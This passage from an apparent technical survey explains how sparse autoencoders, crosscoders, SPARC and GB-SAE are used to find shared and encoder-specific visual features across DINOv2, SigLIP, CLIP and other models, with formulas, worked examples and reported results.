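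A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things because of superposition, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can also happen when feature directions are perpendicular, with no overlap, and simply don't line up with individual neurons. The survey also explains why sparsity helps to recover the features. In theoretical models, a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of a vector need a width only roughly proportional to that number.

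*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* connects this picture to the platonic representation hypothesis. It models an encoder's vector for an input X as

f(X) = A · (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes X has, such as "dog" or "outdoors", and it is the same for every encoder. The strengths M, the directions A and the error η differ between encoders. Two encoders can then agree on every attribute of a photograph although their vectors look unrelated. If the error and the overlap between directions are small, an image's neighbours are roughly the images that share many attributes with it, so the encoders have similar neighbours. The exact distances also depend on M and can differ, as the Aristotelian hypothesis says. If this model is right, comparing encoders by their sparse codes should come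 closer to comparing Z than comparing their vectors does.

### The TopK sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary from the vectors of a frozen encoder. Most of the designs for vision encoders use the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed for large language models. For a vector x of width d and a dictionary of m directions d₁ to dₘ, with m larger than d, it computes

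z = TopK(W(x − b)),

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The learned weights W turn x, minus a learned offset b, into m numbers. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the list (0.1, 2.0, 0.3, 1.5) becomes (0, 2.0, 0, 1.5), so the reconstruction x̂ is b + 2.0d₂ + 1.5d₄. The list z is the sparse code of x. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise the squared error over many inputs,

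L = ‖x − x̂‖².

In a typical setting for vision encoders, d is 768, m is 6,144 and k is 32. The small k makes the directions informative. If k were close to d, the SAE could rebuild almost any vector from arbitrary directions, but with only 32 it has to find directions that recur in many inputs. Low reconstruction error alone doesn't show that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary of unlimited size could rebuild every vector perfectly with k = 1 by storing each one as its own entry.

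Older SAEs add a penalty proportional to the sum of the values in z instead of fixing k. The penalty pulls all active values towards zero, and researchers have to adjust its strength until roughly the intended number of entries is active. TopK avoids both problems and makes it easier to use the same settings for encoders whose vectors have different distributions.

A fixed k gives a blank wall as many features as a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the n × k largest values in a batch of n inputs, so some inputs get more than k features and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the code of one input no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

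Some entries may stop being active on any input. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues initialize W as the transpose of the dictionary and add a loss that trains inactive entries to predict the remaining error.

For a vision transformer, the SAE can produce a code for each patch token, so researchers can map where in an image a feature is active. Training uses no labels, so people give a feature a name such as "dog's ear" after looking at the inputs that activate it most.

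### Matching separate dictionaries

The most direct way to compare two encoders is to train an SAE on each and look for matching features. Features with the same number in the two SAEs don't correspond, just as the encoders' columns don't, and their directions lie in different spaces. So researchers can run both encoders on the same images and compare when the features are active. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two features' activities rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated.

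*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to the networks' own units, without a dictionary. The method resizes the units' activity maps to the same resolution and computes correlations over all images and positions, so two units correlate strongly only if they are active in the same parts of the same images. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five most correlated units, which removes many accidental matches. To compare several networks, it matches the units of each one to those of the same image generator. Units that match the same generator unit form a group, and groups that represent the same thing are then merged.

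*Towards Universality* (2024) used correlations to match the SAE features of two language models. For each feature i of model A, it takes the highest correlation with any feature j of model B:

ρᵢ(A→B) = maxⱼ corr(aᵢ, bⱼ).

The average over all of A's features gives a score for the pair of models. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, weight this average by each feature's total activity Sᵢ over the dataset, so that rarely active features count for less:

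wMPPC(A→B) = Σᵢ Sᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ Sᵢ.

If A has three features with best correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and total activities of 80, 15 and 5, the plain average correlation is 0.53 and the average weighted by activity is 0.82. Cornet and colleagues compute the correlations from one vector per image, usually the class token, because patches don't correspond between encoders with different patch sizes.

The score depends on the direction of comparison. If B contains a counterpart for every feature of A plus an equal number of unrelated features, the score from A to B is high and the score from B to A is much lower. Several features can also have the same best match. For example, "terrier", "poodle" and "beagle" in A could all match a single "dog" feature in B.

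For individual features, Cornet and colleagues define comparative sharedness. It measures whether a feature of one encoder has a better counterpart in encoder A than in encoder B:

Δᵢ = Sᵢ · (ρᵢ(A)² − ρᵢ(B)²).

If a CLIP feature's best correlation is 0.8 in SigLIP 2 and 0.3 in DINOv2, the bracket is 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55. Correlations of 0.5 and 0 also differ by 0.5, but the bracket is only 0.25. Squaring therefore favours features with a close match in at least one encoder. For two groups of encoders, the formula uses the lowest correlation in the first group and the highest in the second, so a feature scores well only if every encoder in the first group has it and none in the second does.

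The Hungarian algorithm avoids multiple matches by pairing features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Suppose A and B have two features each, with these similarities:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A₂ | 0.85 | 0.20 |

If each feature of A is matched to the most similar feature of B, A₁ and A₂ are both matched to B₁. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, because their similarities add up to 1.65, compared with only 1.10 for the other pairing. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses this algorithm to compare SAEs trained on the same network from different starting weights. The feature directions of those SAEs lie in the same space, so their similarity can be measured by the cosine between them. For features from different encoders, the measure would have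 to be something like the correlation between their activations.

Taking the best match requires less computation and gives every feature its own score, so *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) prefers it. In both studies of repeated SAE training, the two rules selected nearly the same pairs.

With separate dictionaries, a missing match is ambiguous. The second encoder may lack the feature, or its SAE may have split the same information differently, for instance into "terrier" and "poodle" instead of "dog".

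### Training one dictionary for several encoders

Joint designs avoid matching by giving all encoders the same numbered list of entries. If training succeeds and entry 17 is "dog's ear" for one encoder, it is "dog's ear" for all of them. Joint training requires vectors from every encoder for the same input, so patch tokens have to cover corresponding areas. This is harder to arrange between DINOv3 and V-JEPA because each V-JEPA token spans two video frames. Joint designs differ in what else they require the encoders to share.

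**Crosscoders.** Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder for comparing layers or whole language models. It adds up contributions from all the encoders to get a single code:

z = ReLU(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + c),

x̂ᵢ = Dᵢz + bᵢ.

Here xᵢ is encoder i's vector for the input, Dᵢ is that encoder's own dictionary, c and bᵢ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The loss is

L = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ · (Σᵢ ‖dₖ,ᵢ‖),

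where dₖ,ᵢ is the direction of entry k in encoder i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because the crosscoder could otherwise evade it by making z small and the directions long.

Every entry therefore has the same activity in all encoders, but its direction and length can differ between them. If only DINOv2 represented lines that meet at a vanishing point, an entry for them could still become active through DINOv2's contribution to the sum. Its length in CLIP would then shrink towards zero, because any length there would add to the penalty without reducing the error.

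Training favours shared features, because an entry that helps to rebuild both encoders' vectors lowers the loss more than an entry that helps with only one encoder's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counteracts this by dividing the entries in advance into a shared set and a private set for each model. It rebuilds each model's vectors from only the shared entries and that model's private ones, so a private entry has a length of exactly zero in the other model. It also selects active entries with BatchTopK instead of a penalty.

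**Universal sparse autoencoders.** A crosscoder's single code can't show which features each encoder would activate on its own. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, compute a separate code from each encoder and require each code to rebuild the vectors of all of them. One training step works as follows:

1. Choose one encoder i at random and take its vectors Aᵢ for a batch of inputs.
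2. Compute their sparse code, Z = TopK(Wᵢ(Aᵢ − bᵢ)).
3. Rebuild every encoder's vectors from this code, using each encoder's own dictionary: Âⱼ = ZDⱼ.
4. Add up the errors, L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZDⱼ‖, and adjust encoder i's weights and dictionary to reduce the total.

This approach is a compromise, because computing codes from all the encoders at every step would take too much memory, and training on one random pair at a time would be slow. Thasarathan and colleagues applied it to DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT, using a dictionary with 6,144 entries.

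The loss favors entries that one encoder can detect and that help to reconstruct the other encoders' activations. Private features are possible, but each takes up one of the k places in the code and helps to reconstruct only one encoder's activations. Nothing directly forces two encoders to activate the same entries on the same image, so their codes can differ.

**SPARC.** Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, add exactly this constraint. For each encoder s, SPARC first computes a list of values hₛ, one per entry. It adds these lists together and selects the k entries with the highest totals. Each encoder then keeps its own values for the selected entries, with negative ones set to zero. For two encoders, four entries and k = 2, this could give:

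| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoder B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

SPARC selects entries 1 and 2 for both encoders, giving the codes (5, 4, 0, 0) for A and (1, 3, 0, 0) for B. On its own, B would have selected entries 2 and 3, so SPARC drops B's strongest entry, 3, and keeps a weak one, 1. Because SPARC makes both encoders use the same entries, that agreement isn't evidence that the encoders are alike. The values can still differ, so researchers can compare how strongly each encoder activates an entry.

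The loss combines two kinds of reconstruction:

L = Σₛ E(xₛ, Dₛzₛ) + λ Σₛ≠ₜ E(xₜ, Dₜzₛ).

E is a normalised squared error. The first sum measures the error in rebuilding each encoder's vector from its own code, and the second measures the error in rebuilding it from the other encoders' codes. Without the second sum, the same entry could be active in two encoders but stand for different things. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders together, giving captions to the text encoder.

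**GB-SAE.** In all the designs so far, an entry has a different direction in each encoder. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) introduces an autoencoder that gives each entry the same direction in every encoder. A fixed random map first converts each encoder's vectors to 768 dimensions. It roughly preserves the distances within each encoder but doesn't align one encoder with another. A single set of learned weights then turns the vectors of all encoders into sparse codes, with 6,144 entries and k = 32.

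A learned gate g assigns each entry a number between 0 and 1, the same for every image and every encoder. It divides the code z into a shared part, g ⊙ z, and a private part, (1 − g) ⊙ z. An entry with a gate of 0.9 sends 90% of its activity to the shared part. The reconstruction of encoder i's vector is

x̂ᵢ = (g ⊙ zᵢ)D_shared + ((1 − g) ⊙ zᵢ)Dᵢ,

with one dictionary D_shared for all encoders and a private dictionary Dᵢ for each. The loss has four terms:

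L = L_total + 0.5 · L_shared + 1.3 · L_align + 0.2 · L_gate.

- L_total is the squared error of the full reconstruction.
- L_shared is the error when only the shared dictionary is used, which prevents the private dictionaries from doing all the work.
- L_align penalises differences between the encoders' shared codes for the same patch.
- L_gate is the average of g(1 − g), which is lowest when every gate is close to 0 or 1.

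The main part of L_align is one minus the overlap of two codes. The overlap is the sum of the smaller value for each entry divided by the sum of the larger. If two encoders' scaled shared codes are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the overlap is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0) / (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.54. A smaller part penalises differences in strength where the codes overlap. As with SPARC, the codes are similar partly because they were trained to be, so their similarity is less informative than how well the shared directions rebuild each encoder's vectors.

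| Design | How it computes the code | What all encoders have in common | What can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | from all encoders together | each entry's activity | directions and their lengths |
| Universal SAE | from one encoder at a time | the numbering of the entries | active entries, strengths, directions |
| SPARC | from each encoder, after a joint selection | the selected entries | strengths, directions |
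| GB-SAE | from one encoder at a time, with common weights | the shared directions | active entries, strengths, private directions |

### Cross-reconstruction

Cross-reconstruction measures how much of one encoder's representation can be rebuilt from another's code. If Zᵢ is the code computed from encoder i and Āⱼ is encoder j's average vector, then

R²(i→j) = 1 − ‖Aⱼ − ZᵢDⱼ‖² / ‖Aⱼ − Āⱼ‖².

R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always guessing the average vector, and negative for anything worse. The benchmark is self-reconstruction, R²(j→j), because a sparse code loses some information even within one encoder. If self-reconstruction reaches 0.7 and cross-reconstruction 0.4, the other encoder's code explains about 57% as much variance as the encoder's own code.

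Like CKA, R² gives most weight to directions with high variance. In the earlier example, where the direction of time accounts for 6% of an encoder's variance, a code that contained everything else would still score 0.94.

For GB-SAE, Zhu and Luo compute the reconstruction R² with the shared dictionary alone, with the private dictionary alone and with both. If R² is much higher with both than with the shared dictionary alone, the private dictionary contains information that the shared one lacks.

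### Firing entropy and co-firing

Thasarathan and colleagues define two measures for single features. A feature "fires" for encoder i on an input if its value in that encoder's code exceeds a threshold. Let Fᵢ be the number of inputs on which it fires for encoder i, and pᵢ = Fᵢ / ΣⱼFⱼ that encoder's share of the total. For M encoders, the firing entropy is

FE = −(1 / log M) · Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

It is 1 if the feature fires equally often for all encoders and 0 if it fires for only one. The co-firing proportion uses C, the number of inputs on which the feature fires for all the encoders at once:

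CFPᵢ = C / Fᵢ.

Suppose a feature fires on 50 images for each of three encoders, but never on the same image. It might fire on dogs for the first, cars for the second and trees for the third. Each share is 1/3, so

FE = −(1 / log 3) · 3 · (1/3) · log(1/3) = 1.

By this entropy measure the feature is fully shared, but the co-firing proportion is 0/50 = 0. If 40 of the 50 images were the same for all three encoders, the entropy would still be 1 because the counts would not change, but the co-firing proportion would rise to 40/50 = 0.8. Entropy measures only whether the encoders use an entry equally often, so the co-firing proportion is needed to show whether they use it on the same inputs.

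| Images on which the feature fires (A, B, C) | Images common to all three | Firing entropy | Co-firing proportion (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 40 | 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 100, 50, 50 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0, 0, undefined |
| 50, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, undefined, undefined |

The fourth row shows a weakness of co-firing. Encoders A and B might fire on the same 50 images, but the proportion is 0 because C never fires. A feature shared by two of the three encoders therefore gets the same score as one that isn't shared at all.

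Some co-firing is also expected by chance. If a feature fires on a fraction q of the inputs for each of three encoders, independently of the others, the expected co-firing proportion is q². This is 0.0025 for a feature that fires on 5% of inputs and 0.81 for one that fires on 90%. A high proportion is therefore stronger evidence that the encoders share a feature when that feature is rare.

Entropy and co-firing are most useful for universal SAEs. A crosscoder has only one code for all encoders, so both measures would be 1 for any entry that fires. SPARC's joint selection also raises them.

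### Relative decoder norm

For crosscoders, researchers compare the lengths of an entry's directions instead. Jiralerspong and Bricken define the relative decoder norm of entry k in encoder A as

R = ‖dₖ,A‖ / (‖dₖ,A‖ + ‖dₖ,B‖).

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, near 1 a feature private to A, and near 0 a feature private to B. The encoders' vectors need to be on a similar scale first. If A's vectors were ten times as long as B's, A's directions would tend to be longer too, and shared features would look private to A.

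Equal lengths don't show that two encoders use a feature in the same way, and the directions themselves can't settle this when the encoders have different spaces. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) use a relative norm difference instead, which the second paper writes as

Δ = ½ · [(‖dₖ,A‖ − ‖dₖ,B‖) / max(‖dₖ,A‖, ‖dₖ,B‖) + 1].

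Both formulas give 0, 0.5 and 1 in the same cases, but they differ in between. If a feature has length 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B, R is 0.75 and Δ is 0.83, so a cutoff of 0.8 would class it as private to A under Δ but not under R.

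## Which visual features do the encoders share, and which belong to one of them?

Researchers trained one dictionary on several encoders and found many features that all the encoders use, from plain colours to animal faces. The features that only one encoder uses mostly fit that encoder's training objective. In DINOv2 they concern perspective and depth, while in SigLIP some respond both to an object and to its written name. Most of this evidence comes from DINOv2, SigLIP, CLIP and supervised ViTs, and there is much less for the JEPA family.

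### How often the encoders use the same features

Thasarathan and colleagues trained their universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) on the final-layer patch tokens of DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT, using ImageNet photographs. They left out the class tokens because SigLIP has none, and resampled DINOv2's grid so that the tokens of all three encoders covered the same patches. They then counted how often each of the 6,144 features was active in each encoder on ImageNet's validation images.

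More than 1,000 features had a firing entropy of about 1, so the three encoders used them equally often. A second group had an entropy of around 0.6. A feature used equally often by two encoders and never by the third would score 0.63, so two of the three encoders probably share the features in this group. Very few features scored below 0.2, where almost all the activity comes from one encoder.

The encoders agreed less often on individual patches. When DINOv2 activated a feature on a patch, both other encoders also activated it 27% of the time on average. The figure was 34% when SigLIP activated one and 33% when the ViT did. These rates are well above chance, except for very common features. About a hundred features were more consistent, with all three encoders activating them together 50 to 80% of the time.

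Thasarathan and colleagues take the lower figure for DINOv2 as a sign that SigLIP and the ViT share more features with each other. The measure can't establish this, because it counts only patches where a feature is active in all three encoders. That count is the same for every encoder, so a lower proportion for DINOv2 means that the feature was more often active in DINOv2 while inactive in at least one of the others.

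The features that contribute most to the reconstructions range from simple to complex. Some respond to yellow or blue areas, others to thin, wiry objects or to a bird against the sky. Others respond to bolts, whether metal or rubber, to dogs' faces without the eyes, or to the faces of animals in a group. The dictionary also worked on images unlike its training data, explaining 69% of the variance in DINOv2's vectors on photographs of textures and 75% on celebrity portraits, compared with 77% on ImageNet. Explained variance fell more for SigLIP and the ViT. For the ViT, it fell from 59% on ImageNet to about 46% on both the textures and the portraits.

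Encoders that share a feature can still respond to it somewhat differently. To test this, the researchers started from an artificial image and adjusted its pixels to make a feature as active as possible, separately for each encoder. For simple shapes and textures, the images made for DINOv2 contained larger patterns than those made for the other encoders, and DINOv2 also responded more strongly to large curves. For a feature that responds to brown grass, some of the images contained birds, so the feature may partly represent animals that live in grass.

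The researchers also trained a separate SAE on each encoder and looked for the universal features in each one. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. Of the universal features, 38% had a counterpart in the ViT's dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's, while random directions had none. The features most often active in all three encoders were more likely to have a counterpart. Many of the rest appeared only in joint training, so they may be an artefact of it.

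### How much of each encoder the shared features explain

Counting features gives a rare feature as much weight as a common one, whereas cross-reconstruction scores depend on explained variance. Thasarathan and colleagues found scores above zero for every pair of encoders. When Zhu and Luo later repeated the measurement, the USAE explained 61% of the variance in an encoder's activations using that encoder's own code, but only 20% using another encoder's code.

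Their own design, GB-SAE, seems to show much more sharing. On DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT, its common and private dictionaries together explained 60% of the variance on average, and the common dictionary alone explained about 54%:

| Encoder | Both dictionaries | Common dictionary alone | Added by the private one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| SigLIP | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
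| DINOv2 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| CLIP (added after training) | 0.83 | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.35 |

For DINOv2, the private part adds 0.12 instead of 0.06 if one measures the vectors after GB-SAE's random map.

However, the 54% comes from rebuilding each encoder's vectors from that encoder's own code, not from another encoder's. In principle, DINOv2 could use one third of the common directions, SigLIP another and the ViT the rest. The common dictionary would then explain a lot of variance even if the encoders shared no features. The alignment term in the loss discourages this, but the 54% doesn't measure how well it worked.

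In a retrieval test, Zhu and Luo rebuilt images from the common dictionary alone and checked whether one encoder's version of an image was closest to another encoder's version of the same image. With four encoders and about 5,000 images, this was true for 3% of the images, compared with 0.02% by chance, so the codes clearly have something in common but are far from interchangeable. After the researchers trained a linear layer to align the encoders' original vectors, the right image came first 96% of the time. The encoders therefore share enough information to identify an image, but the dictionary alone captures only part of it.

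The private dictionaries look small partly because the loss also trains the common dictionary to reconstruct the vectors on its own. Together, the common and private dictionaries explain 60% of the variance, compared with 71% for an ordinary SAE trained on a single encoder. Some of the remaining 40% could be specific to one encoder.

To add CLIP, Zhu and Luo froze the common dictionary and trained only a linear map into it and a new private dictionary. The common part explained about half of CLIP's variance, nearly as much as for the original encoders. The private part explained another third, or about 40% of all the variance explained, compared with 10% for the original encoders. This may be because CLIP has more features of its own, or because the frozen common dictionary couldn't adapt to CLIP. The total of 0.83 is higher than an ordinary SAE achieves, perhaps because training can adjust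 the linear map to make CLIP's vectors easier to reconstruct, so it isn't directly comparable with the other totals.

SPARC gives higher cross-reconstruction scores than the USAE. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report these shares of variance explained for DINOv2 and CLIP:

| Code from | CLIP image vectors | DINOv2 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP image encoder | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
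| CLIP text encoder (captions) | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Each image encoder's code explained more than 80% as much of the other encoder's variance as that encoder's own code did. Captions explained CLIP's image vectors better than they explained DINOv2's, which is consistent with DINOv2 keeping more of the information that captions leave out.

These scores are probably too high. SPARC selects entries jointly, so CLIP's code already contains information from DINOv2 about which entries to use. In a version where each encoder selected its own entries, DINOv2's code explained 46% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors, compared with 73% for CLIP's own code. CLIP's code predicted DINOv2's vectors less accurately than guessing their average would. But even DINOv2's own code explained only 7% of their variance in that run, so this failure is weak evidence about what CLIP contains.

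The same selection step explains most of SPARC's best-known result. For each entry, the researchers compared the labels of the 50 images that activated it most in each encoder. The overlap was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.26 when each encoder selected its own entries. It was 0.22 for the USAE, although its reconstruction of DINOv2 explained only 11% of the variance in this test, compared with 77% in Thasarathan and colleagues' experiment.

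A more practical test suggests that SPARC's entries correspond between encoders. DINOv2 was trained without text, but SPARC can use an object's name to highlight the matching region in DINOv2's tokens. The overlap between these regions and the true outlines averaged 0.143 on COCO photographs, nearly as high as the 0.157 for CLIP's image and text encoders.

### Geometry in DINOv2, writing in SigLIP

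Thasarathan and colleagues looked for features that belong to one encoder by examining those with the lowest firing entropy. Several of DINOv2's features respond to perspective cues, such as edges and surfaces that lead towards a vanishing point. Others respond to groups of objects at different depths or to ground that slopes uphill. Two respond to scenes viewed at an angle, one from the left and one from the right. Some respond to parts of solid shapes, including the top face of a box, its corners and the rim of a dome.

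The researchers attribute these features to DINOv2's two training tasks. Matching different crops of an image rewards encoding information that stays the same across views, and predicting hidden patches rewards encoding how a surface continues. This explanation is plausible but untested. DINOv2 was also trained on different data from the other two encoders, which could explain the features instead.

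The USAE found the features for left and right views in patch tokens, while the earlier experiment, which showed that view matching removes the difference between left and right, used a single vector for the whole image. The two findings therefore don't necessarily conflict. DINOv2 trains its patch tokens to predict what hidden patches contain, so they are more likely to keep the direction of a line.

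SigLIP's private features combine pictures and writing. One responds to star shapes and to the word "star", or even some of its letters, on a bottle cap or a sign. Another responds to musical instruments and printed music notes, and a third to the letter C. The dictionary included only SigLIP's image encoder, so these features must come from how training on captions shaped that encoder. A caption for a photograph of a shop sign often repeats the words on the sign, so recognizing those words helps the encoder match the image to its caption.

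Zhu and Luo describe a similar division for the private dictionaries of GB-SAE. The features in DINOv2's dictionary emphasise geometric structure and spatial patterns, those in SigLIP's group images in ways that fit language, and those in the supervised ViT's respond to textures and fragments of shapes that help distinguish classes. In both studies, the researchers judged the features by looking at example images and did not count how many private features fall into each category.

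Whether a feature counts as private also depends on which encoders are compared. Zhu and Luo added ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, to the original three encoders. ConvNeXt's private dictionary, used alone, explained only 6% of ConvNeXt's variance, compared with 11% for the supervised ViT and over 20% for both SigLIP and DINOv2. ConvNeXt and the ViT are both usually trained as classifiers, so each probably had a close counterpart in the group, while SigLIP and DINOv2 had none. DINOv2's perspective features might count as common if the comparison included DINOv3 or I-JEPA.

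### What CLIP shares with language models

Cornet and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of 21 encoders and matched the features afterwards, so the training did not favor shared features. To compute the scores below, they took each feature's highest correlation with any feature in the other model, then averaged these correlations, weighted by the feature's activity. The scores are for the last layers of the large models on about 118,000 captioned COCO photographs. BERT, a language model never trained on images, received only the captions.

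| Features of | in CLIP | in SigLIP 2 | in DINOv2 | in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | | 0.278 | 0.208 | 0.203 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.320 | | 0.236 | 0.249 |
| DINOv2 | 0.270 | 0.290 | | 0.216 |

CLIP and SigLIP 2 matched each other better than they matched DINOv2, as expected from their shared objective. Surprisingly, CLIP's features matched BERT's almost as well as they matched DINOv2's, and SigLIP 2's matched BERT's slightly better than DINOv2's. All these correlations are low, but with so many photographs, the best match among 8,192 unrelated features would typically have a correlation of only about 0.01 if activity were normally distributed.

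The training objective matters most in the final layers. When features from any layer could be matched, CLIP's average correlation was higher with DINOv2 (0.486) than with SigLIP 2 (0.446). Early layers of different image encoders seem to represent much the same things, whatever the objective. By contrast, scores between image and text encoders did not generally fall when Cornet and colleagues used only the last layers, so the features that images and text share are mostly in those layers.

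They then searched for CLIP features that other encoders trained with captions share but purely visual ones don't. The first group consisted of SigLIP 2, DFN (Apple's variant of CLIP) and a second SAE trained on CLIP itself, which helped to exclude features that depend on the SAE's random starting weights. The second group consisted of DINOv2, a supervised ViT and MambaVision, a classifier that is only partly a transformer. Among the top 1% of CLIP's features, 81 in all, they identified these kinds:

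- children of a certain age in a certain situation, such as a birthday party or a baseball game
- cats and dogs doing something unusual, such as wearing a tie or sitting on a laptop
- rooms of a house, for instance a bathroom, whether the picture shows the sink, the toilet or the bath
- all types of one vehicle, such as steam trains, freight trains and high-speed trains
- photographs that look old
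- things from one part of the world, such as elephants, zebras and giraffes, or pizza and lasagne
- things one can ride, including horses, skis, bicycles and jet skis

The pictures in most of these groups share a word or an association but don't look alike. A horse and a jet ski, for example, look little alike, but English uses "ride" for both. Old-looking photographs are the exception, since they share grey tones and blur. Features for zebras alone or pizza alone did not make the list, presumably because purely visual encoders have them too.

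If captions are the source of these features, language models should have counterparts for them. Cornet and colleagues therefore repeated the search, this time for CLIP features that match BERT and a second language model, DeBERTa, better than they match any of the three visual encoders. The new top 1% contained most of the same kinds of feature, and 16 of its 81 features were also in the first list. If the two lists were unrelated, we would expect them to share fewer than one feature.

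This is good evidence that the features correspond to things people mention in captions, but weaker evidence that training on captions caused them. The features could also come from the training images, because CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DFN learned from very broad collections of web images, whereas two of the three visual encoders learned only from ImageNet, which was built around object categories. Comparing encoders trained on the same images with and without captions, such as CLIP and Web-DINO, would separate the two explanations.

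### Evidence on JEPA and video encoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models provide some evidence on I-JEPA, the still-image forerunner of V-JEPA. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected frozen vision encoders to a frozen language model through a linear map. They trained the map so that the language model could describe images, and added a loss that penalized errors in how the language model's existing text SAEs reconstructed the visual tokens. A patch showing a cat should then activate the SAE's feature for the word "cat".

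This training adds a loss that forces visual tokens to resemble text features, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the two share features naturally. Without the loss, the resemblance depended on the language model. Visual tokens gradually came to resemble text in the later layers of Google's Gemma models but never did in Meta's Llama 3.1.

The location of the active features is more informative, because the added loss doesn't specify it. When a feature for a visible object was among the most active, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the patch that activated it most was inside the box drawn around the object. With the smallest Gemma model, it was 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and 20% for CLIP. With CLIP, the "cat" feature was often most active on a patch of background. CLIP did better with larger language models but remained well behind DINOv2.

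The order fits the training objectives. DINOv2 and I-JEPA both predict the content of hidden patches, so their tokens have to depend on position, whereas CLIP's loss applies only to a vector for the whole image. The researchers also tried to change the language model's output by editing only the patches of one object. On a scale from 0 to 2, replacing the object scored 1.46 with DINOv2, 0.81 with I-JEPA and 0.18 with CLIP. Removing it scored about 0.4 with both I-JEPA and CLIP.

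I-JEPA learned from photographs, so these results don't show which features V-JEPA has for motion. In 2024, Kowal and colleagues looked for shared concepts in video transformers. Thasarathan and colleagues describe that method as extracting concepts from each network separately, then matching them by the examples they had in common. Kowal and colleagues found concepts that several video networks shared, but their study predates V-JEPA 2.

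### Alignment as signal, bias and noise

If encoders share features but combine them differently, their sparse codes should agree better than their original vectors. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy tested this with 30 sets of vectors for COCO images and captions. The image-only encoders were DINOv2, MAE and BEiT (also trained by masked prediction), and the rest included CLIP, SigLIP 2 and several language models. The researchers trained an SAE on each set and computed mKNN with k = 10 on both the original vectors and the sparse codes.

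The sparse codes agreed better than the original vectors for most pairs of encoders, by up to about 0.24. The gain was clearest between images and text. The exceptions were mostly pairs within one modality, such as two image encoders trained with captions. MAE's agreement with other encoders improved especially. Its original vectors agreed unusually little with theirs, as Huh and colleagues had also found, but using sparse codes removed most of that difference. MAE may therefore represent many of the same attributes as other encoders but give them very different weights.

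Part of the gain could come from how the researchers prepared the codes. They removed features active on more than 10% of the inputs, which may have eliminated components that carry little information about a particular image. Subtracting the average vector, a much simpler step, also raised agreement for every pair, but by at most about 0.06.

They explain these results with their model of shared attributes, to which each encoder gives its own strengths M and directions A. In this model, the similarity of two inputs is the sum of three parts:

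f(X₁) · f(X₂) = Σᵢ M₁ᵢM₂ᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ M₁ᵢM₂ⱼ(Aᵢ · Aⱼ) + noise.

The first sum is the signal, taken over the attributes that both inputs have. The second sum is part of the bias and arises because the directions Aᵢ and Aⱼ of different attributes overlap slightly. The noise comes from what the encoder has learned imperfectly.

Suppose every photograph has four attributes, each with strength 0.5. Two photographs with three attributes in common have a signal of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and two with one in common have a signal of 0.25. If bias and noise change each similarity by at most 0.1, the first pair is always closer than the second. All encoders of this kind would therefore give each photograph nearly the same neighbours.

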